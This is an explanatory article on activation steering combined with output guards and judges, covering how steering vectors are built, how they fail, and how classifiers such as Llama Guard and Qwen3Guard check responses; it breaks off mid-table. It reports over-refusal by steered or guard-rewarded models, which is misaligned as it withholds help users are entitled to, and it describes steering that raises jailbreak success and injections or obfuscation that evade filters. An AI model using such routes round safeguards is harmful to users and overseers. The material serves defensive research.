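# Output guards and judges for language models under activation steering

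## Steering a model's activations and checking its text afterwards

Activation steering changes a language model's behavior by editing the numbers it computes as it writes, without changing its weights (the parameters fixed by training). An output guard is a separate component that reads the finished text and decides whether the user receives it. An operator can combine the two by having the guard check the steered model's text. Researchers use a similar setup to test steering methods, but the text usually goes to a judge, a second language model that scores it for the experiment, and no user is waiting for the answer. There is far more evidence on judges in experiments than on guards in deployed systems.

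### Making a steering vector and adding it

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Each token has a list of numbers, typically several thousand, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, so the list is a running total of what all the layers so far have contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream and the numbers in it activations. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

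Each layer operates on the running total of earlier layers' outputs, so anything added halfway through the network reaches all later layers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40, which leaves half the network to act on the addition.

What to add depends on an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis: a high-level concept such as refusal corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving along the direction gives more or less of the concept. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) names difference-in-means as the most widely used way to find such a direction. The researcher runs two sets of contrasting texts through the model, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

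v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here h⁺ stands for activations on texts that show the behaviour, h⁻ for activations on texts that don't, and v is the steering vector.

Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, computed a vector for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They took 100 questions in which the user states a mistaken belief and paired each with two answers, one endorsing the belief and one correcting it. They ran both answers through the model, averaged the layer-20 activations over each answer's tokens, and took the difference between the two averages. The vector is the mean of these differences over the 100 questions.

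An older method, Activation Addition, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". *From Weights to Activations* (2026) says that averaging over many pairs produces more robust vectors, which makes sense because the prompts in a single pair will differ in many ways unrelated to the concept. Using a hundred pairs doesn't fully solve this problem. Sharma and colleagues point out that their two kinds of answer also differ in wording, and that they never compared their vector with a random one of the same length, so part of its effect may be generic disagreement.

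Applying the vector takes one line:

h′ = h + αv

The steering strength is α. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour, a negative α pushes away from it, and α = 0 gives the unsteered model, which serves as a control. The token positions at which the vector is added also matter. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition adds its vector at one token position, while Contrastive Activation Addition, its successor that uses many pairs, adds it at every token during generation. Strengths don't transfer between models. Sharma and colleagues scaled all their vectors to length one and tried values of α from −6 to 30. At α = 6, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote usable answers, but Mistral 7B had already broken down.

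Some methods remove a direction instead of adding one. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, mention clamping, which holds the activation's component along a direction at a fixed value. Clamping at zero removes the direction. For a unit vector v, this gives h′ = h − (h·v)v. Addition, by contrast, moves every activation by the same amount, however much of the concept was already there. For example, if v = (1, 0), α = 1.5 and h = (0.5, 2), adding αv gives (2, 2) and removing v gives (0, 2). For h = (9, 2), addition gives (10.5, 2) and removal still gives (0, 2).

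Conditional steering applies the edit only when a detector, often one that reads activations, flags the text. The developer documentation of Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives an example that amplifies a model's joke features when a condition about pirates is met. By contrast, *CounterSteer* (2026), a defense against instructions that an attacker has hidden in tool output, uses no detector and steers at a fixed strength across all tool output.

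### Guards and judges

A guard is a function of two things, the request x and the response y, and it returns one of two values:

G(x, y) → pass or block

The guard's input should include the user's request because the same answer, such as "Yes, two tablets is safe", can be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. In *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of controls on deployed AI systems, Ansari (2026) defines output filtering as a runtime layer between the model and the end user. The filter may be a separate classifier, a set of fixed rules, or the same model checking its own output. If a steered model checks its own output with the steering still on, the steering vector affects the verdict as well as the answer.

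A judge takes the same two inputs and returns scores:

J(x, y) → one or more numbers

Wu and colleagues use a language model as a judge. The judge gives each steered response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the target concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The same model can also act as a guard if a threshold on its scores determines which responses to block, such as any that score 0 for fluency.

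At runtime, the guard's verdict changes what a user gets. The guard has to judge every response within the time a user will wait, and it has no reference answer. Offline, the researcher generates the texts first and scores them whenever convenient. Sharma and colleagues generated 1,550 answers for each of 200 combinations of model, strength and defence, or 310,000 in total. Three language models then judged the answers, but only a fixed sample of 250 per combination when a defence was on. Sampling is reasonable in an experiment, but an operator who checked the same share would deliver about five in six answers unchecked. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) argues more broadly that the steering literature has concentrated on constructing vectors and left open how to test them under the constraints of deployment.

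Experiments on harmful requests usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of those requests that an evaluator counts as answered harmfully. The evaluator is generally a judge or classifier that makes errors, so a lower ASR can mean that more attacks failed or that the evaluator missed more of the successful ones. In sycophancy experiments by Sharma and colleagues, which measured a different rate in the same way, the choice of judge changed the result by up to 45 percentage points in the least reliable conditions.

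### One request from prompt to delivery

Suppose an operator wants a model to refuse harmful requests more often. The operator computes the steering vector v by subtracting activations on harmless prompts from activations on harmful ones, then adds it to the model's activations at moderate strength during every reply. A user then asks how to kill the weeds between paving stones.

The serving software splits the question into tokens, and the model runs them through its layers. At the chosen layer, the software adds the scaled steering vector αv to the residual stream. The remaining layers process the shifted activations, and the model produces a first token. The software appends that token to the input and repeats the process, with the same addition each time, until the model emits its end marker. Because each token chosen under steering becomes context for later ones, even a small addition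 can change a long answer considerably.

The finished text is an instruction to pour boiling water on the weeds, scrape out the roots and brush fresh sand into the joints. The guard receives the question and this text but not v, α or the activations, so it can distinguish a steered answer from an ordinary one only by how it reads. It returns "pass", and the software delivers the text. If it had returned "block", the operator would have needed a replacement for the text.

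With a different answer or a different verdict the same request could have ended in any of four ways.

| | Guard passes it | Guard blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answer (boiling water, fresh sand) | The user gets useful advice | False alarm: the user loses useful advice, perhaps over the word "kill" |
| Bad answer (mix bleach with vinegar, which gives off chlorine gas) | Miss: the user gets dangerous advice | The dangerous advice never arrives |

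Each row gives one error rate. The miss rate is the share of bad responses that the guard passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. For example, if 50 of 1,000 responses are bad and the guard passes 10 of them, its miss rate is 20%. If it flags 19 of the 950 acceptable responses, its false-alarm rate is 2%.

Now let better steering cut the bad responses from 50 to 10, and let both rates stay put. Only 2 bad responses get through, where 10 did before. But the guard now blocks 8 bad responses and about 20 acceptable ones, so roughly five blocks in seven are mistakes. An operator who watched only the blocked pile might conclude that the guard had got worse. (Whether the rates would in fact stay put is a separate matter. Steered text can read differently from the text on which someone first measured the guard.)

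Checking the output requires a criterion for "bad". If the refusal vector is too strong, the model may answer the weeds question with "I can't help with that." This is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. A guard that checks only for dangerous content will pass this answer because the text contains none, even though the answer doesn't help the user.

### Why an operator might want both

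A guard can block an answer but can't improve it, so if a steered model wrote only harmful answers, a perfect guard would leave the user with none. Steering acts earlier and changes what the model writes, but it applies the update h′ = h + αv without checking the resulting text. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a vector that works on some inputs may have a weaker effect, no effect or even the opposite effect on others. *CounterSteer* found a related limit. For one class of attack, an adaptive search produced blandly worded injections that evaded its fixed-strength steering.

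*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that obfuscation or indirect phrasing can often get past text filters, and recommends using them as one of several components, including monitors that read activations.

The argument for combining steering with a guard depends on the two failing on different requests, because a guard that tends to miss the same bad answers that survive steering adds very little. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives reason for caution, although their second layer filtered the memories that went into the prompt, not the output. With that filter in place on Llama 3.1 8B, steering away from sycophancy lowered the judged rate of sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%. The rate fell under all three judges, but the drop wasn't statistically significant under any of them. They conclude that the filter is the dependable part and that their data don't show that steering adds to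 it.

Prompting is a simpler way than steering to change what a model writes, and it beat every steering method that Wu and colleagues tested on two small Gemma models. An operator should probably have a reason to prefer steering before working out how to guard it.

### What providers offer

Ansari surveyed the documentation of four large providers as it stood on 22 May 2026 and found that all four offer output filtering, each in a different form. Amazon Bedrock sells a configurable filter with harm categories and thresholds. Anthropic enforces its policy on its own servers and returns a refusal to the developer as a structured stop reason. OpenAI has a free moderation endpoint that developers must call themselves. Google's Vertex AI lets the developer set one of five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of harm.

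The taxonomy's twenty mechanisms don't include activation steering, so Ansari doesn't rate it. The closest entry is monitoring a model's internal activations, which none of the four providers offers through its API. Reading activations requires less access than editing them, so it would be surprising if any of the four offered editing. However, Ansari searched the documentation by keyword rather than reading it line by line, so failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one.

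Goodfire, a smaller company, has sold steering through Ember, a hosted service that let customers steer open Llama models. Goodfire's *our approach to safety* lists filtering user inputs and model outputs among its safeguards, so Ember combined steering with text filtering. According to API Evangelist, a site that profiles API providers, Goodfire is now consolidating this work into a platform called Silico.

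Anyone other than the provider who wants to steer a model needs direct access to its activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model on hardware they control. A provider's built-in filter doesn't run there, so they also have to supply their own guard. The usual options are open safety classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

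## How steering fails, and which failures show in the text

A guard can act only on what appears in a response. Steering can fail in at least five ways: the unwanted behaviour persists, the text collapses into repetition or broken language, the model refuses or hedges on harmless requests, an unrelated behaviour shifts, or the answer is fluent but wrong. A careful reader could spot some of these failures in a single response. Others can be detected only by comparing the response with a reference answer (a known good answer to the same request) or by computing statistics over many responses.

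### A vector that is too weak or too strong

The simplest failure is that adding the steering vector does very little. This can happen because the difference-in-means calculation doesn't guarantee that the model uses the resulting direction to produce the behaviour.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, give an idea of how often this happens. They built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as asking clarifying questions, using analogies and refusing borderline requests, in three open-weight models: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A vector passed if steering with it produced a statistically significant shift in a judge's score for its own behaviour, in the intended direction on at least one of six sets of prompts and in the wrong direction on none. On each Gemma model 52 vectors passed, and on Qwen 47 did, so 22% to 30% of the behaviours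 had no reliable vector, depending on the model. Such a shift can still be small, so probably fewer vectors are strong enough for an operator's purposes.

When steering fails like this, the response still contains the behaviour that the operator wanted to remove. A guard can detect it from a single response, but only with a criterion for that behaviour. A check for dangerous advice can catch the bleach and vinegar in the weeds example whether or not anyone tried to steer the model away from it. Sycophancy is harder to catch, because an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief looks like any other agreement unless the guard can identify the belief as mistaken.

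When a vector has too little effect, the obvious response is to raise the steering strength, but too much strength makes the text collapse. Later layers learned to process activations within a certain range, and a large addition pushes the activations outside it. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites two earlier papers for the finding that steering disrupts the model's normal distribution of activations and harms fluency. Collapse probably also gets worse as generation continues, because each garbled token becomes context for the next.

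The safe range of steering strengths varies widely between models. For each vector, Ong and colleagues searched for the widest range at which every sampled text passed automatic tests for repetition and improbable wording. They expressed strength as a fraction of the average activation length at the steered layer. The limit fell between 0.008 and 0.06 for the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, and between 0.3 and 0.8 for those on Qwen2.5-7B. A strength of 0.3 would therefore be within the limit for every vector on Qwen but at least five times too high for every vector on Gemma.

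Collapsed text shows in one response, and a reader doesn't even need the request to recognise it.

### Refusing too much and too little

Steering for another trait can cause over-refusal if that trait's vector points partly along the refusal direction, which the operator in the weeds example used as a steering vector. Adding the trait's vector then also adds some refusal, and the model starts to turn down harmless requests. If the vector points partly the opposite way, adding it reduces refusal, and the model answers harmful requests it would otherwise have declined. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

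In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in six chat models (Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3B to 32B). They steered the models towards and away from traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness, sycophancy and self-awareness, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave the steered models harmful requests from the public benchmark JailbreakBench, both plain and inside two simple attack templates. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible.

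Steering raised the attack success rate (ASR) by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. In the paper's opening example, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised the ASR from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. That example is far from typical, since across all traits and strengths, steering changed the same model's ASR by an average of 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 points under one of the templates. An operator who tested a vector only on plain requests could easily miss the larger effect under a template.

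The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised the ASR, which makes sense because both should make a model more compliant. But steering towards coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, for no obvious reason. Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the changes much better. For each vector, Li and colleagues calculated how fast the ASR rises with steering strength:

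slope = (ASR at α = 1.5 − ASR at α = −1.5) / 3

For each model, they then fitted a straight line that predicts this slope from the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variance in five of the six models, but almost none in the sixth, Qwen 3B. On Qwen 14B, a 0.1 decrease in cosine went with about 18 more points of ASR per unit of strength. The fits use only the template that showed the clearest effect, and the correlation and p-value reported for Qwen 3B imply only about nine vectors for that model. The direction of the relationship is therefore more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

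False refusals followed the same pattern. On the Qwen models, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points along the refusal direction and sharply increased refusals of benign requests. The self-awareness vector points against the refusal direction and reduced them. So a vector that makes a model easier to jailbreak can also make it look more helpful on ordinary requests, and an operator who tracked only complaints about refusals would see an improvement.

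A guard can detect a needless refusal from a single response if it also reads the request, because "I can't help with that" is the right answer to some requests. Excessive hedging is harder to detect. Whether three warnings about boiling water are too many depends on what a good answer would have contained, so a guard usually needs a reference answer. A change in the rate of needless refusals is detectable only across many responses. An operator would need roughly 420 responses to harmless requests from the steered model, and as many from the unsteered one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 4% at the 5% significance level.

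A good prediction doesn't establish the cause, so Li and colleagues also removed the overlap from each vector before adding it to the model. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length one, the edited vector is

v − (v·r)r

which is at right angles to r. On the five models larger than 3B, this shrank the average change in ASR by roughly 15% to 25%. The overlap therefore causes part of the damage. If it caused nearly all of it, as the strong correlation might suggest, removing it should have worked much better. Li and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true: other directions besides r also control refusal, and later layers may rebuild the component that the edit took out.

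### Learning which component to remove

Li and Kasneci, who also worked on that study, pursued the idea that the standard refusal direction is the wrong one to remove. Their method, CAST (Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering), keeps the formula v − (v·r)r but uses an optimiser to search for the direction r whose removal best restores the model's safety.

The optimiser tests each candidate for the repaired vector on three kinds of prompt. On harmful requests, it tries to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered model to produce typical refusal words such as "cannot". On prompts that bring out the steered trait, the candidate must produce nearly the same output probabilities as the original vector. On harmless requests, it must not make refusal words more likely than they are without steering. The last two requirements are constraints, so when a candidate violates one, the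 optimiser gives that constraint more weight in the next step.

Li and Kasneci tested CAST on three models with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They measured the ASR on plain harmful requests and under six kinds of attack, three of which were not used in training. The table gives averages over the three traits and all seven conditions, at α = 1.

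| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed (CAST) | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Some cases are much worse than the averages. On Llama, the highest ASR for any combination of trait and attack was 4.7% without steering, 51.2% with the original vectors and 8.3% with the repaired ones.

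The repaired vectors kept most of their intended effect. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 10, and the shift in that score averaged 105% of the original vector's shift on Qwen 7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen 14B. False refusals of ordinary instructions barely changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, false refusals rose by at most 4.2 points relative to the original vector, and that rise mostly reversed a fall the original vector had caused. In a test on Qwen 7B, removing two learned directions instead of one lowered the attack success rate a little further but more than halved the intended effect.

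On Llama, steering in either direction made the model less safe, so a vector doesn't always have a safe direction. Under one automated attack, the original vectors raised the ASR by 29.9 points at α = 1.5 and by 23.6 points at α = −1.5. The slope formula would turn these into about 2 points per unit of strength, which looks almost harmless. Tests of a vector should therefore compare each strength with no steering. Vectors repaired with CAST raised the ASR by at most 4.6 points in every combination of model, strength and attack that Li and Kasneci report separately, including both steering directions.

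CAST targets safety and over-refusal. On prompts about the trait, it keeps the output close to what the original vector produced, so there is little reason to expect it to repair any loss of fluency or accuracy that the vector caused on those prompts.

### Shifts in behaviour that nobody asked for

Compliance with harmful requests is one of many side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 responses per model, using each vector at five strengths, and had a judge model score every response for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured the size of each side effect as the rate at which the behaviour's score changed with steering strength.

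Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points over a vector's whole usable range of strengths. A few were large. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative (volunteering suggestions nobody had requested) by 1.09 points. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so general disturbance of the model doesn't explain these results.

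The scores should be read with some caution. A second judge model largely agreed with the first, but when one of the researchers rated responses for 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge reached the preset threshold for only four.

About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which vectors made the models more expansive or more terse. In the weeds example, a steered model might give the same correct advice and then add three tips about the lawn. That answer is fine on its own, so someone can detect the shift only by comparing many steered and unsteered responses to the same prompts.

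Side effects between traits also aren't symmetric. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, so it can't predict both effects when their signs differ.

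Ong and colleagues also found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal. This doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues, because the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues counted harmful answers, and their strongest results came from jailbreak prompts. Ong and colleagues scored how strictly a model treated borderline requests, without jailbreaks, and used only steering strengths that left the text intact. A strongly negative cosine still seems a good reason to test a vector against jailbreaks, but a cosine near zero doesn't show that the vector is safe.

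Since measuring every side effect is expensive, Ong and colleagues tried to forecast them from unsteered text. They trained a linear probe p for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the model's activations at a later layer. They also fitted a linear map W, which estimates the activations at that later layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast effect of a vector v on the behaviour is then

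(Wv)·p

The forecast is made by carrying the vector forward through the model and measuring how far it points in the probe's direction. Among the tenth of effects forecast to be largest, the predicted sign was right in 68% to 78% of cases, against 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine similarity did almost as well on signs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The forecast was generally better than raw cosine at ranking which behaviours a vector would raise or lower most, and it also covers behaviours that have no working vector. However, the tenth forecast to be largest contained only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be largest, so the forecast can help an operator decide what to test first but can't replace testing.

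### Fluent answers that are wrong

Steering can also make a model get things wrong while it still writes well. Models store many concepts in overlapping directions, so a vector for one concept can disturb others that the model needs to recall a fact or do arithmetic.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on such losses. Its test suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures how strongly the steered concept appears in the text, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The side effects include losses of fluency, relevance, knowledge and mathematical ability, and changes in bias, truthfulness, ASR and false refusals.

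The comparison covered 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, of which 19 edit activations, two use prompts and two retrain the model. The targets were 500 concepts from a catalogue of features found inside Gemma models, so the results are more about adding a topic to the text than suppressing a bad behaviour.

Steering can reduce relevance much more than fluency. SteerScope uses Wu and colleagues' 0-to-2 scores for concept, relevance and fluency. On English prompts to Gemma-2-9B, the steering method ReFT-r1 lowered relevance by 0.91 points but fluency by only 0.22. The text often stayed readable but drifted away from the question.

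A guard that reads the request can detect an answer on the wrong subject. To detect a wrong figure in an answer on the right subject, it needs a reference or must be able to produce the right figure itself. Users' requests don't come with answer keys, as benchmarks do. Yang and colleagues also scored their multiple-choice knowledge questions from the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, so their results measure lost knowledge but do not show how convincingly a steered model would write out its mistakes.

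On Gemma-2-2B, weak steering with some vectors improved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that particular concepts interact with particular abilities, since random disturbance would presumably do similar harm in both directions.

Side effects generally grew with strength, and no activation method beat prompting on the overall trade-off. On both models, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects on average. One such method, A-PSR, learns a vector and adjusts its strength from token to token. On English prompts to Gemma-2-9B, it raised the concept score by 1.41 points and lowered relevance by 0.20, compared with 1.08 and 0.04 for prompting. An operator who needs the stronger effect might accept the greater loss of relevance.

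The comparison with prompting depends little on how the eleven side effects are weighted. Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings, and in at least 99.8% of them no other method beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings concentrated on a few metrics, this held for 89% of them on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. Both models are small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

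An operator who tests only in English may underestimate how much steering harms fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, a plain difference-in-means vector lowered fluency by 0.26 points on English prompts and by an average of 0.58 points in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The concept appeared about equally strongly in both cases.

### What a harm classifier is aimed at

The table sets out the five failures, with examples from the question about killing weeds between paving stones.

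| Failure | Example | Mechanism | Where it shows | Would a harm classifier catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted behaviour persists | "Mix bleach with vinegar" | The vector is too weak or doesn't control the behaviour | One response; sycophancy also needs a reference | Yes, if the behaviour is harmful |
| Text collapses | "Pour the pour the pour the" | Activations leave the range that later layers can process | One response | No |
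| Harmless request refused or hedged | "I can't help with that" | The vector overlaps with the refusal direction | A refusal shows in one response, read with the request; hedging usually needs a reference; a changed rate needs many responses | No |
| Unrelated behaviour shifts | Correct advice plus three tips about the lawn | The vector also moves other behaviours | Many responses, compared with the unsteered model | Only individual harmful answers |
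| Fluent but wrong | "Cold water will kill the roots" | The vector disturbs knowledge or reasoning | Beside a reference answer | Only if the error is recognisably dangerous |

A harm classifier such as Llama Guard can help when steering fails to suppress harmful answers, or when a vector for another trait makes the model more willing to give them. But repetitive text, needless refusals, long-winded answers and wrong dates usually contain no harmful content, so a classifier that works as intended will pass them.

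Success against one failure is also weak evidence about the others. In SteerScope, a method's rank on false refusals had a weak or negative correlation with its rank on most other side effects. An operator who chose between vectors by counting harmful answers could pick a very bad one. Li and Kasneci reran CAST on Llama's corrigibility vector without the constraints that protect the trait and limit false refusals. The original vector had put the attack success rate 18.4 points above the unsteered model's. The new version put it 0.7 points below, the lowest of any version they tried, but raised false refusals by 50 points. A harm classifier would have had almost nothing to block in that model's output, even though the model refused about half of the harmless test requests.

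## Safety classifiers that read the finished response

Llama Guard, a series of open models from Meta, is an obvious choice for an operator who needs a guard for a steered model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that test models with hostile prompts and found that Llama Guard was the classifier those papers used most often. A guard of this type is itself a language model, retrained to write a verdict instead of an answer.

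### From a list of harms to a verdict

The developers start with a list of harm categories. Qwen3Guard, a family of open guards from Alibaba, works much like Llama Guard. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) lists eight categories for responses: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, political falsehoods and copyright violation. The advice to mix bleach with vinegar doesn't clearly fit any of them. The closest is probably suicide and self-harm, whose definition includes "dangerous activities that could lead to serious injury or death".

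The serving software puts the user's request and the model's response into a template. Qwen3Guard's template also contains a task description, the safety policy, the categories and the required output format. The guard processes the filled template as an ordinary prompt and predicts the next tokens. Qwen3Guard's developers trained it on 1.19 million labelled examples, so it almost always continues with a verdict. Llama Guard's verdict is the word "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line.

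The word alone doesn't show how close the decision was. Before it picks a token, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, convert Llama Guard's logits for the two words into a probability. Written for "unsafe", their formula is

P(unsafe) = exp(ℓ_unsafe) / (exp(ℓ_safe) + exp(ℓ_unsafe))

The guard blocks the response if this probability reaches a threshold τ. If the bleach answer gets a logit of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the probability is 0.73. The guard blocks the answer at τ = 0.5, which is equivalent to choosing the more likely word, but allows it at τ = 0.8. Lowering τ reduces the miss rate and raises the false-alarm rate.

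Without the probability, an operator has no threshold to adjust. Ganguly and colleagues calculated how many safe requests the smallest Llama Guard 3 model would flag if it had to catch 95% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark. Using only the verdict words, it would have to flag all of them. Using the probability, it would flag 36%. On another benchmark, AdvBench, the figure was still 75%, so the threshold can't rescue a guard that separates the two groups badly. (These tests used requests, so the figures for responses may differ.)

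To choose the threshold τ sensibly, an operator needs labelled examples of the text the guard will check. *PGuard* (2026) calibrates separate thresholds for requests and responses. A steered model may likewise need its own threshold, since one tuned on ordinary responses may give a different miss rate on steered ones.

### Classifiers that see only the response

Some classifiers score the response by itself, without the template. OpenAI's moderation endpoint worked this way in the comparison by Wan and colleagues. Such a classifier cannot judge an answer like "Yes, two tablets is safe". It can also flag refusals as harmful, because they often name the dangerous thing they decline to help with. For one model, the endpoint flagged 34 responses that a human annotator had not counted as harmful. Of these, 32 contained standard refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other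 weapons.

When an operator steers a model towards refusal, the endpoint may flag more responses as the model declines more requests about weapons. This could badly mislead the operator, because the model would seem to be getting more dangerous.

A classifier can also fail because it detects the wrong kind of content. Wan and colleagues tested a toxic-language classifier, which flagged 3 of 1,040 responses. None of the 3 was among the 48 that the annotator had labelled harmful, since most of the 48 gave harmful instructions without abusive wording.

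### Middle verdicts, refusal flags and written policies

Guards that return only "safe" or "unsafe" have to assign borderline cases to one of the two. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the operator's policy. To create training examples for it, the Qwen Team split the data in two, trained a strict and a permissive guard on each half, and used them to label the other half. The team labeled an example "controversial" when the strict and permissive guards disagreed.

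An operator can count controversial responses as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team compared the two modes by F1, a score that combines precision, the share of flagged responses that really are bad, with recall, the share of bad responses that the guard flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the 8B model, strict mode scored higher on the SafeRLHF benchmark (70.5 against 64.2), and loose mode scored higher on XSTest (93.7 against 92.1). The benchmarks differ in what they count as unsafe, so neither mode suits every benchmark.

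Qwen3Guard also reports whether a response is a refusal, which may be more useful for steered models. On two benchmarks, the 4B version caught 98% to 99% of refusals, and 83% to 91% of the responses it marked as refusals were refusals. The guard can also classify the request. If it marks the request safe and the response a refusal, the response may be an over-refusal.

The harm verdict doesn't measure whether a model refuses too often, as a training experiment by the Qwen Team shows. The team rewarded a small model, Qwen3-4B, whenever the guard rated its output safe. In the model's ordinary mode, its safety rating from a different guard rose from 64.7% to 100%, but its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the safety rating reached 98.1% with a refusal rate of 5.3%. Li and Kasneci saw something similar when they dropped the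 constraints from their repaired steering vector.

Fixed lists of harms don't cover some failures, such as endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Qwen3Guard's policy is text in a prompt, so an operator could rewrite it to add them. But the guard was trained on examples labelled under the original policy, and I would not assume that its verdicts follow the new wording.

 A general-purpose model can apply criteria that the operator writes from scratch, without any retraining.

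### How far to trust published scores

General-purpose models do reasonably well as guards. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several on complete responses from five benchmarks. Without extra training, GPT-5.5 had an average F1 of 86.1, below Qwen3Guard-8B (88.5) but above Llama Guard 3 (81.9) and Llama Guard 4 (80.6). The newer Llama Guard 4 also scored below Llama Guard 3 in the Qwen Team's tests (67.5 versus 70.7).

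In each comparison, the authors' own guard scored highest. Yu and colleagues' guard, SentGuard, averaged 88.7 across five benchmarks, but they built one of those benchmarks in the same way as SentGuard's training data. Without it, SentGuard averages 86.2, slightly below Qwen3Guard at 86.8 and WildGuard, another open guard, at 86.5. The Qwen Team reports an average of 83.9 for its 8B model, using the better of the model's two modes on each benchmark. Using strict mode throughout gives 83.6.

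Scores for the same guard can also differ widely between papers. Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 45.2 on SafeRLHF in the Qwen Team's report and 88.7 in *SentGuard*, but its scores on the three other benchmarks that both papers report agree to within about a point. The two groups presumably used different subsets or labels for SafeRLHF.

F1 also depends on how many responses are bad. In the earlier example, where better steering cut the bad responses from 50 in 1,000 to 10, the guard's F1 would fall from 73 to 42 even though its error rates hadn't changed. An operator should therefore ask for the two error rates separately, and preferably measure them on the steered model's output.

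### Checking a response while it streams

Many chat services show an answer as the model writes it, so users start reading before there is a finished response to check. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for Polish language models that offers two ways to handle this.

In synchronous mode, the guard waits for the complete response and runs all its filters on it. These include classifiers for harmful, erotic and aggressive text, and lists of banned words and patterns. If the response fails, the guard can prompt the model for a corrected version before the user sees anything. In streaming mode, the guard holds back tokens until a sentence ends, checks the sentence, and releases it if it passes. At the first violation, it cuts off the stream and sends a refusal. It can't correct the answer, because the user may already have read the earlier sentences.

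On a test set of 1,600 items, the complete guard had a recall of 95% for neutral prompts and 92% for adversarial ones. Among its individual classifiers, the one for harmful content had a recall of 94% on its own test data, but the one for verbal aggression reached only 68%.

Checking sentences separately can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose the weeds answer reads "Pour a cup of bleach into the joints. Then add a cup of vinegar." Each sentence might pass alone, but the mixture gives off chlorine gas. SentGuard avoids this by checking the request together with everything the model has written so far. It could stop the answer before the vinegar appeared, though the user would already have the sentence about bleach.

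The added delay depends on whether the model waits for each check. Yu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per guard call and estimated the total delays by replaying recorded responses. Their average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks. The table shows the calculated delays for such a response at 40 tokens per second.

| Method | Guard calls | First text appears after | Response complete after |
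|---|---|---|---|
| Check the whole response before showing it | 1 | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
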